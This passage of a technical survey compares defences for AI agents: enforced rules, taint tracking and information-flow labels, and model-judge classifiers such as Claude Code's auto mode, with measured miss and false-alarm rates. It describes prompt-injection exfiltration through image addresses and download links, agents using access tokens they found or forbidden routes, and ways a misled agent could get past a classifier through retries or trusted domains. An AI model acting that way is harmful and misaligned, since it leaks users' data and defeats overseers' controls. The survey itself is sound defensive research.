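An accountant who works in desktop Excel all day would notice the restriction immediately. Administrators can exempt a site's owners or selected groups, but an agent that acts with an exempt person's permissions might then get the links again. No single setting covers the whole organisation, so administrators have to apply the restriction site by site or through sensitivity labels.

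The rule also leaves some routes open. Copilot can still read a protected file, so an injection could lead it to put some of the text in an image address, as happened with other data in EchoLeak. Blocking remote images would close that route for every file and inconvenience users much less, but a stolen link could still leave in some other way. An organisation with very sensitive files may have reason to use both rules.

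### Rules the model reads and rules that software enforces

A rule is predictable only if software enforces it. Developers also write rules in plain language for the model to read, often in a file stored with their code. One such rule might be that the agent must never use a password it finds, but this depends on the model interpreting the rule correctly and following it.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 small software projects with tests hidden from the agents, and compared results with no file, the rules file and a neutral file of about the same length. Claude Code worked on all 20 projects, and the comparisons for the other agents used 12. The agents' permission prompts were off throughout.

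Three of the agents also worked on tasks that tempted them to do something forbidden:

- use an old route to a service after the approved one had refused them;
- use a destructive administrator command;
- follow a planted instruction to send an access token to a given address;
- install an invented software package that a project file recommended.

Dhuri ran each temptation 15 times per condition. For all but the package task, Dhuri also placed a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate blocked and recorded any request on a fixed list, without using a model to decide.

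Agents attempted forbidden requests in five of the 90 runs behind the gate. Three of those runs had no file and two had the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Another 45 runs used the neutral file and no gate. In seven of them, the same kinds of request reached the simulated service, which refused them in three of the seven.

These numbers do not show whether the rules file made agents behave better. An error in Dhuri's script put every run with the rules file, and every run with no file, behind the gate, so nobody knows how those agents would have behaved without the gate. The package task had no gate, but no agent installed the package either with the rules file or with no file. The best sign that the file helped came from OpenCode. In all five of its relevant runs without a file, it used an access token it had found. With the rules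 file, it tried to do so only once, and the gate stopped the token from reaching the service. Five runs are too few to settle whether the file helped.

The study gives better evidence that agents interpret the same rule differently. One line in the file required a key for detecting repeats on any operation that could be retried, such as a payment. Another required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the key requirement where the task had not mentioned it. It scored 99.0% on the hidden tests when it had no file, but only 67.7% when it had the rules file. No other agent's score changed by as much as 2.5 points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible. That makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on such a file, because even a reasonable reading of a rule can differ from what its writer expected.

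The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, because Dhuri knew the forbidden requests in advance and put them on the list. The result shows that enforcement is useful when a team can say exactly what to block. It doesn't help with a leak through a service that the team has deliberately permitted.

Developers could try to convert their written rules into enforced ones, but most of these rules have no ready-made equivalent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and compared their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. These figures cover only the rules that Yan's method found. When a person read a sample of complete files, the method had found about two-thirds of the rules that the person did.

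Whether a control can enforce a rule often depends on what the control can examine. Claude Code can enforce a ban on a particular command because the command's name is in the tool call. It has no built-in control for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because its permission rules match commands and file paths and do not search content for secrets. Yan also notes that some rules depend on information the control doesn't have, such as where data came from or whether anyone approved its use. If a company bans sending anything from its finance folder to outsiders, a fixed rule can recognise a file in that folder, but it cannot recognise a summary of the file unless other software has recorded where the summary came from.

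## Taint tracking and information-flow labels

Unlike a fixed rule, taint tracking keeps a record of where data came from, because its labels stay with the data when the agent transforms it. A summary of a file in the finance folder would then have the same restrictions as the file, however the model worded it.

Taint tracking is older than language models. TaintDroid, a system from 2010, followed private data through phone apps. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each value as it moves from one place in memory to another. A language model reads a whole conversation and writes new text, so a tracker has to estimate which parts of the conversation affected the result.

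### Labels for secrecy and integrity

A secrecy label records who may learn a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. A supplier's invoice in the user's inbox needs both because it is confidential and an outsider wrote it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which both labels can be sets of people, arranged in a lattice like Denning's. The secrecy label lists permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a text that draws on both. The integrity label lists possible writers, and it grows when documents are combined. If the same groups can edit the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the combined text. Many systems use a simpler version in which data is either secret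 or public, and either trusted or untrusted.

Integrity labels also cover false data that contains no instructions. Kim and colleagues list attacks that use such data separately from prompt injection, and give altered payment details as an example. The label depends on who could have written the text, so the software doesn't have to decide whether a sentence is an instruction.

### From source to sink

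With labels, the invoice task would run roughly as follows:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and, by default, public.
2. The email search returns the invoices. The software labels each one as readable by its sender and recipients, and marks the body as untrusted.
3. The invoices join the conversation, which takes on the combined label of everything in it.
4. The model proposes an email to the user. Nobody can say exactly which passages shaped that proposal, so the software gives it the conversation's label.
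5. Before the email tool runs, the software compares the labels with a policy.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies, both enforced by ordinary code rather than a model. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second allows a call to send data only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. The second policy alone would not stop a stranger from steering the agent, but it would limit what the stranger could gain.

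In this example, the integrity policy would block the summary if sending email counts as consequential, because the agent read untrusted invoices and everything it did afterwards became untrusted too. This is over-tainting, in which labels spread until the agent can do almost nothing. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary agent in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent completed 93.3% of its tasks without label checks and 20.0% with them.

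### CaMeL

One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that takes this approach. One model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python, and a separate, quarantined model processes the untrusted data. CaMeL also checks where a tool's arguments came from before the tool runs.

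For the invoice task, the plan would be to search the mailbox, have the quarantined model summarise the results, and email the summary to the user. A hidden instruction in an invoice might distort the summary, but it could not add another recipient to the plan.

The drawback is that CaMeL has to plan before it knows what the emails contain. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tested CaMeL on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks that combine everyday agent work with injection attacks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of the attacks but let only 31.0% of the legitimate runs finish. It took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Sequeira and Iqbal's own system. They had an interest in the outcome, and the tests included AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, which suit CaMeL poorly. CaMeL had completed none of these in AgentDyn's own evaluation.

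*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove in advance that a plan written in Python cannot leak data, because Python lets a program change the type of a value or inspect its own structure while it runs. Some languages designed for information-flow control can check for leaks before the program starts.

### FIDES

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores the data separately and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the data. If the task requires a summary, an isolated model with no tools reads the stored data and writes one. FIDES stores the summary too, so the conversation remains trusted throughout.

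Sometimes the planner has to know what the data contains, such as whether an email requests a meeting when the user has asked the agent to add any that are requested. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept the answer, since a single yes or no gives a stranger very little control, while still rejecting free text from the same email. This is a limited, deliberate exception, similar to declassification for secrets.

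Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which few of these tasks needed. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The benchmark counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reviewing the records.

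The checks therefore provided all of the protection, and FIDES mainly let the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
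| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the policy already allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the stored values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Across all four environments, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Today's models would probably do even better.

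They could not recover all of the loss, however, because some of it is intentional. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the software cannot distinguish from obeying an injection.

The perfect security result also depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks could appear. Even the list of an email's readers is an estimate, because a recipient may have forwarded the email.

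Another way to reduce over-tainting is to label an answer using only the messages that affected it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies these messages and regenerates the answer from them alone. The new answer is about as useful as the original and can have a less restrictive label.

### Influence without copied text

An agent may read a web page that tells it to send its research notes to an outside address. The notes may contain no text from the page, so a tracker that looks for copied text can miss the page's influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls this implicit control influence. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, searches an agent's logs after a run for this influence, for copied or paraphrased text, and for data that the agent stored in one session and used in another.

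NeuroTaint starts from each call to a sink and works back to the untrusted sources that could have affected it. It looks for a unique marker it attached to the source earlier, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. It also compares the call with short sections of long documents, since an injection may occupy only one paragraph. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. If the model predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. This prediction is weaker evidence than a copied marker.

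To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted data influences a sink. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES. The table shows how many scenarios each flagged in the benchmark's thirteen families.

| Scenario family | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence present** | | | |
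| Unique marker copied | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Wording copied or nearly copied | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Specific string copied | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Evidence spread over a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Paraphrase over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline paraphrase | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Source trusted or unlabelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Control without copied text | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
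| **No influence** | | | |
| Source and sink in the same run | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Several sources or a shared topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Facts the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Fourteen of the false alarms came from the shared-topic family, where it was wrong every time. An agent that reads untrusted articles on a subject and then writes about that subject from other sources might therefore regularly trigger false alarms.

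The comparison makes FIDES look worse than it should. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it did not recognise their tools. The baseline also judged runs by whether they contained a known path from source to sink, whereas the system that Costa and colleagues built would treat any call the model made after reading a poisoned page as untrusted, whether or not the call repeated the page's words. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark of unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and the baseline both found almost every case.

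FIDES controls where private data goes but does not stop the implicit flows that Denning described, in which an observer infers a secret from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because full noninterference would rule out most useful work.

Cai and colleagues also tried adding a model judge, which saw only the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. They told it to assume that the influence was real and decide whether to block the action. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also cleared 8 of the 187 real flows. GPT-4.1-mini dismissed the same 16 and cleared 61 real flows. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, since untrusted data can influence an action without making it harmful. The experiment suggests that a strong judge can remove a tracker's false alarms while missing few real flows. It did not test a judge as an alternative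 to NeuroTaint, so it does not show how many of the flows a judge would have found without the tracker.

NeuroTaint analyzes runs only after they finish, so it cannot retrieve data that has already left, but it could still help when the harm comes later. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, while the background software in the ReLeak attack took at least a minute to request the link in a saved document. An audit straight after the run might leave time to delete the document, if someone had listed saving a file as a sink.

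### Data read in a later session

Labels normally disappear when a session ends. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to its memory and uses it in a report days later. A tracker that starts afresh each session has no record that the saved note is confidential. NeuroTaint saves the label with the note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note, which is how it caught 28 of the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents.

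A permission system could do the same while the agent is running. It would then have the record of origin needed to recognise planted memories like those in the CoSnitch attack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. An agent's explanation of why it acted may therefore leave out the false memory that caused the action.

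Saved labels are useful only if other software preserves them and the agent cannot change them. Few of the systems Wang and colleagues surveyed had any reported protection against tampering with their records. An injection that can write to the agent's memory might also be able to rewrite the label. Other programs may also ignore the label. In ReLeak, a correct label on the saved document would have helped only if Microsoft's background software had checked it.

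### FlowSeal

FlowSeal deals with outsiders who persuade an agent to reveal someone's private records. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often failed to recognise such requests. In one test, an outsider asked the agent to complete its part of a shared document. In another, the outsider supplied a mixture of true and false records and asked the agent to delete the false ones, so the remaining records revealed which were true.

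FlowSeal's interceptor, which is ordinary code outside the model, examines every tool call. When a call reads data, the interceptor runs it and notes which private records appear in the result. When a call would write or share something, it works through these steps:

1. It extracts the content and the destination.
2. If the destination is on the trusted list, it runs the call immediately.
3. If the destination is on the blocked list, it stops the call.
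4. For any other destination, it looks for tainted records that the destination has no authority to receive. If there are none, it runs the call.
5. If there are some, an isolated language model compares those records with the proposed content, and the interceptor blocks the call if the content reveals anything from them.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each. When the agent had detailed instructions to obtain consent, 52.2% of private items leaked through the shared document and 75.6% through the deletion request. With FlowSeal, those shares were 0.5% and 2.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 44.7% with the instructions. In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion request leaked 34.7% of the items when the defence relied on a model's advice, and none with FlowSeal.

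Much of this depends on the isolated model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every unresolved case, the agent completed no harmless tasks. Every recipient in the test was unknown to FlowSeal and the data owners ignored requests for consent, so the labels alone did not allow the agent to send anything. The remaining over-tainting would still frustrate users who want the agent to share information. In another test, where the owners were willing to consent, FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the records they would have shared, while the other defences released at least 61.0%.

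### Agent-Sentry and running costs

Agent-Sentry learns what normal use looks like instead of relying on a written policy. The agent reports where it got each argument in a tool call, and a classifier compares the pattern with earlier runs. Agent-Sentry then checks unclear cases against an allow-list of known values, such as recipients and account numbers, and sends those still unclear to a model judge.

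On Sequeira and Iqbal's benchmark of 5,380 runs, Agent-Sentry had a miss rate of 3.2% and a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, and it sent only 3.1% of decisions to the judge. On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, which it had not seen in training, the false-alarm rate rose to 35.6%. Users in those tasks often leave the agent to find details such as account numbers in a file, and a number from a file looks much like one from an attacker.

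Its main weakness is that an injection may have misled the same model that reports where the data came from. Agent-Sentry compares these reports with the text the agent read, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Sequeira and Iqbal also tested the judge alone, which gives a more direct comparison than the NeuroTaint experiment. With carefully tuned instructions, the judge had a miss rate of 4.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, close to the full system's results. With a basic prompt, the rates were 24.5% and 18.0%. The tracking layers made the result depend much less on the quality of the judge's instructions.

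A judge call takes about 1.2 seconds, but Agent-Sentry needs so few that it adds less than a tenth of a second to an average run. FlowSeal increased running time by 37% compared with an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues give no timings for FIDES, though each question to its isolated model adds a step. These delays seem tolerable for most office work. The larger burden may be the time people spend labelling data, describing tools and keeping those descriptions current.

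### The Copilot Cowork message

In PromptArmor's test, Copilot Cowork followed a stranger's instructions in a skill and sent the user a Teams message with links to her private files. Suppose Cowork had been tracking labels.

The secrecy label on the links should name the user as the only permitted reader, which requires the software to give a download link the same label as the file it opens. The result of the secrecy check then depends on how the policy describes the sink.

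| Description of the sink | Who receives the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A private message to the user | The user | Allowed |
| A message whose images Teams will load | The user and the server that hosts the images | Blocked |

The tracker would have correctly followed the private data from the files to the message, but a policy that treated the user's inbox as the only destination would still have allowed the message.

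FlowSeal's algorithm has this weakness. Its trusted list starts with the person who owns the data, and it runs calls to trusted destinations before checking for private records, so a message to the user would go out without that check. Shim and colleagues' confidentiality proof covers only destinations labelled as external, so it does not apply here. They also exclude prompt injection from the attacks FlowSeal is meant to stop, so they do not claim that it covers the Cowork case. Moving the content check ahead of the trusted list might not be enough, since the isolated model checks for information from the records and might find only harmless web addresses.

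Integrity labels could also stop the message, but only if the software labels the skill as untrusted and the policy counts a message to oneself as a consequential action. It isn't obvious that designers should label the skill as untrusted, since the user added it herself and a skill is useful only if the agent follows it. Microsoft's exemption suggests that its designers did not consider a message to oneself consequential.

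FIDES can also apply separate rules to different parts of a call. A policy might require a trusted source for the recipient but accept untrusted text in the body, so that the agent can send a summary of a web search. This works for plain text, but if the chat program loads images, whoever influences the body can add a recipient. Costa and colleagues evidently considered links in their test policy, which let the agent send some Slack messages after reading untrusted data if the messages contained no web addresses. A similar rule in Teams would have stopped the Cowork message.

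Replies to the user need the same attention as tool calls. FIDES treats replies as inconsequential by default and checks only tool calls, though Costa and colleagues note that a designer can extend the checks to replies. Agent-Sentry leaves out attacks that change only the agent's reply. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in a reply, so neither system in its standard form would have checked it.

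Secrecy tracking is therefore only as good as the description of what each sink does after it receives data. Tracking can show that a message contains private data even after the model has rewritten it, but it can't detect that Teams loads images, so someone has to include that in the policy.

An integrity check requires less of this knowledge because it depends on what led to the action, not on where the data will go. If the designers had marked the skill as untrusted and counted every outgoing message as consequential, the check would have blocked the Cowork message even if they didn't know how Teams handled images. The same policy would stop an ordinary agent from sending the user a morning briefing based on her email. FIDES could still send one by keeping the emails hidden from its planner, but the text of the briefing would be untrusted, and the briefing's safety would again depend on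 how Teams handled that text.

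## Risk scoring by a model judge

Someone has to specify in a taint tracker that Teams loads images, but a model judge may not need this rule because language models have learned a lot about how software behaves. The judge still has to apply what it has learned to the right tool call, and published tests are mixed on how well judges do this.

### How a judge reaches a decision

A judge receives the proposed tool call, instructions for rating it and some context. The context can range from the user's request alone to everything the agent has read and written. The judge may answer yes or no, choose a category or give a score, and ordinary software turns the answer into a decision. If the judge gives a score, designers can set two thresholds and have the system ask a person about any call that scores between them, much like the soft and hard boundaries in IBM's risk-adaptive access control.

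Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, uses yes-or-no answers. When fixed rules have not already settled a tool call, it goes to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The classifier works in two stages:

1. A quick filter answers with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the call runs.
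2. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same input again, reasons through it and gives a final answer.

Most calls pass the quick filter, so only a few need the slower reasoning. After repeated refusals, auto mode normally refers the matter to the user, but Claude Code stops if it has no way to reach one.

Auto mode also suspends any user rule that allows every shell command or every Python script, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply.

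### What auto mode's classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It also reads the project's instructions file for Claude, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could cause a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already approved an action. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, which often contain text from strangers. A prompt injection on a web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier directly.

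The classifier rarely needs the missing text. If an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside server, the action is wrong whatever the web page said. But the classifier does lose information about where data came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. A taint tracker would record the number's source, which is one reason to combine the two methods, as Cai and colleagues did with NeuroTaint.

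The instructions tell the classifier to check a call against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for. Anthropic supplies more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- destroying or exfiltrating data, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk;
- weakening security, such as turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions;
- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from an outside repository or sending data to a service the user never specified;
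- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software without the usual checks.

The user's request has to cover the specific action, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Anthropic has since divided the rules into hard blocks and soft blocks, and a user can override a soft block by asking for the exact action it covers. The built-in rule against exfiltration is a hard block, so to get past it the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

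### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test | Actions | Rate measured | Quick filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced false alarms from about one call in twelve to one in 250, but it also cleared some harmful actions that the quick filter had caught.

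The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The exfiltration test is much larger, but its attempts are artificial. Some put credentials in web addresses, a method close to the one used to extract data in several of the Copilot attacks, but Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for these attempts.

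In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In Anthropic's examples of these misses, such as deletions and infrastructure changes, the danger was visible in the command, so they are little evidence of how well the classifier foresees delayed effects.

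Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement over skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In its August comparison, human reviewers missed far more than the classifier did.

### A base-rate example

Error rates can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. Anthropic's rates would give:

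- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40
- misses, if the harmful calls resemble the exfiltration test: 10 × 5.7% ≈ 0.6
- misses, if they resemble the overreaching actions: 10 × 17% ≈ 1.7

The system would therefore miss fewer than one harmful call on average in the exfiltration case, and one or two if the agent was overreaching. It would block about 48 or 49 calls, roughly four in five of them by mistake, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%.

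The quick filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms. The reasoning stage avoids about 800 of them and adds at most about one extra miss. That is probably a good trade for routine programming, where a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry once, but it may not be if the missed action deletes a company's customer records.

Asking the user about every block would mean only about 50 prompts in 10,000 calls. But most would be about harmless actions, which could cause approval fatigue.

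Retries also give a misled agent more than one chance to get an action past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 16% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier is likely to block similar actions for the same reason, but the calculation shows why Anthropic limits the number of refusals in a session.

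### Effects and names

Anthropic instructs the classifier to assess what an action will do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents.

Under one current rule, auto mode lets an agent push code to the project's own repository but blocks the push if the code would send secrets elsewhere when the project's automated build runs it. The repository is a legitimate target, and the leak would happen later, on another computer. This requires judging a downstream effect, which would be hard to do with a fixed rule because code can send data out in so many ways.

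However, Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it lacked context about the user's environment. For example, a push that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode now checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination. According to the settings reference, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the repository's name, host or other information available to the classifier indicates otherwise.

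Administrators can give the classifier more context by listing trusted repositories, domains, storage and services. By default, the classifier treats only the current working folder and the repository's configured remote copies as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own server. Listing the server prevents that false alarm, but the classifier then relies on the stated target again, because it uses the list to decide what counts as external. It may therefore approve an upload to a trusted domain that forwards data or hosts strangers' accounts, as Bing and Anthropic's file service did.

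Anthropic has partly addressed this. A private repository is not automatically an acceptable place for secrets or personal data, and an organisation can specify who may receive data from each sensitive location. Administrators write these entries in ordinary language, so they could also tell the classifier that Teams loads remote images. A taint-tracking policy needs the same fact, but software would apply that policy every time, while a classifier might overlook the entry.

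In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork, a similar judge would have received the whole Teams message, including the download links in its image addresses. It might have flagged the message because displaying it would give those links to a stranger, or approved it because the user was the only recipient. Anthropic gives no results for self-addressed messages. A judge would have made no difference if Microsoft's exemption had let the message skip it.

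### Asking about several kinds of harm

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a system whose judge has to consider an action's effects explicitly. AgentTrust first applies 170 fixed rules and can then ask a language model about ambiguous cases. The model rates five dimensions of risk:

- data exposure;
- system impact;
- credential risk, meaning the risk to passwords and access keys;
- scope creep, meaning that the agent does more than the task requires;
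- reversibility.

The model judge also recommends allowing the action, warning about it, blocking it or sending it for review. AgentTrust uses the more severe of the model's and the rules' verdicts.

Yang tested the rules and a judge, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), on 300 scenarios written during development and 630 written separately. When Yang combined the two, the judge reviewed every action the rules had not blocked, including those classed as clearly safe under the rules.

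| System | Misses, 300 scenarios | False alarms, 300 scenarios | Misses, 630 scenarios | False alarms, 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge only | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Rules and judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Of these three, the combination missed the fewest dangerous actions and raised the most false alarms, as expected when either part can block a call. In a pilot, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules were inconclusive. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

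The comparison probably favours the rules. Yang wrote both the rules and the labels for the 300 scenarios, and added rules after seeing what the system missed in the larger set. A current model would probably also be a better judge than DeepSeek-V3. The judge raised many of its false alarms over routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the organisation's policies. Auto mode's trusted-environment settings are meant to supply this kind of information.

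Yang did not test whether rating five dimensions works better than asking for a single verdict. None of the dimensions covers who will eventually receive the data. A message to the user with a private link in an image address should score high on data exposure, but only if the judge considers the request sent when the image loads.

### How much history to show

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and earlier tool calls, but not their results. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do better with more context or less. It used 100 runs of agents doing security testing, in which a client permits attacks on some systems and forbids them on others. The tasks tempted agents to exceed those limits. Five professional testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls and, by majority vote, classed 7.7% as violations.

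Eight models judged the calls with five different amounts of context. The table shows three of the models, with the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Context | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy only | 100% / 0.1% | 98% / 0.1% | 99% / 0.1% |
| Policy and user's request | 21% / 10% | 6% / 12% | 19% / 9% |
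| Request and earlier tool calls | 13% / 7% | 14% / 9% | 57% / 3% |
| The same, with summaries of results | 14% / 7% | 15% / 9% | 60% / 2% |
| Full transcript | 14% / 6% | 16% / 8% | 56% / 3% |

These judges missed nearly every violation when they weren't shown the user's request, because nothing in a tool call shows which systems the client has put off limits. Even a well-written general policy cannot supply this information.

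Anthropic found the opposite problem when it removed the user's messages from auto mode's input. The classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. The difference probably comes from the instructions. Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so almost every action looks unauthorised when the classifier can't see the user's request.

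Adding earlier tool calls led GLM-5.2 to miss fewer violations and raise fewer false alarms, but it made both Claude models more lenient. The Sonnet 4.6 result is especially relevant because auto mode's classifier ran on that model at launch and received similar context. Sonnet 4.6 missed 57% of violations in ScopeJudge, compared with 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test.

The gap is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's miss rates apply to other kinds of work. It does not mean that auto mode misses more than half of harmful actions, since the tasks and instructions differed and ScopeJudge did not use auto mode's two stages. Some of the judges' errors may also be matters of opinion, since all five experts agreed on only 88% of the calls.

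Giving the judge more context also costs more. For GLM-5.2, the price per thousand calls rose from $1.38 with only the policy and request to $6.01 with the full transcript. AgentTrust reduces this cost by sending its judge only the new part of a long session and a summary of the previous verdict. Yang estimated a saving of 87% in a simulation, but the simulation never called a model, so it did not test whether the shortened input changes the verdicts.

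### Harm spread over several steps

An agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each step can look routine, so a judge that considers them separately may miss the leak. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that a permission system should predict what a series of actions will lead to.

DreamGuard is a small neural network that keeps a compact numerical summary of the run so far. Before each action, it does the following:

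1. It adds the proposed action to the summary and predicts the state that would follow.
2. It scores the risk that the action will cause immediate harm, and the risk that the run is moving towards harm.
3. It blocks the action if the immediate risk is high enough. Otherwise, it pauses the agent if the combined evidence is above a second threshold, and allows the action if it is not.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually. They then tested it on other SafetyDrift runs and, with the same thresholds, on three other benchmarks.

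| Benchmark | Main risk | Harmful runs missed | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Gradual build-up of harm | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | Data leaks and misuse of access | 22.8% | 9.8% |

SafetyDrift has the best result by far, but its test runs came from the same benchmark as its training data. Judging by the percentages, the test also seems to have included only about 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, so a single error would change a rate by nearly four points.

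These rates are per run, while auto mode's is per call, so they are not directly comparable. If auto mode's errors were independent, an agent that made 50 calls at a 0.4% false-alarm rate would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

The best evidence that prediction helps comes from ASSE-Security. When Lin and colleagues removed DreamGuard's prediction of the next state, false alarms rose from 9.8% of safe runs to 25.4%, while the share of harmful runs DreamGuard caught barely changed. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with more than five seconds for two of the systems that used language models.

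However, DreamGuard learns to predict only what the agent will observe next. After emailing its user, an agent normally observes a confirmation that the message was sent, but not the mail program's later request for an image. DreamGuard could learn that such messages are risky only if its training data included similar messages labelled as harmful.

AgentTrust takes a simpler approach and looks for seven known sequences of actions, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. Switching this feature off did not change Yang's results, but both sets of scenarios tested actions one at a time, so they could not have shown a benefit.

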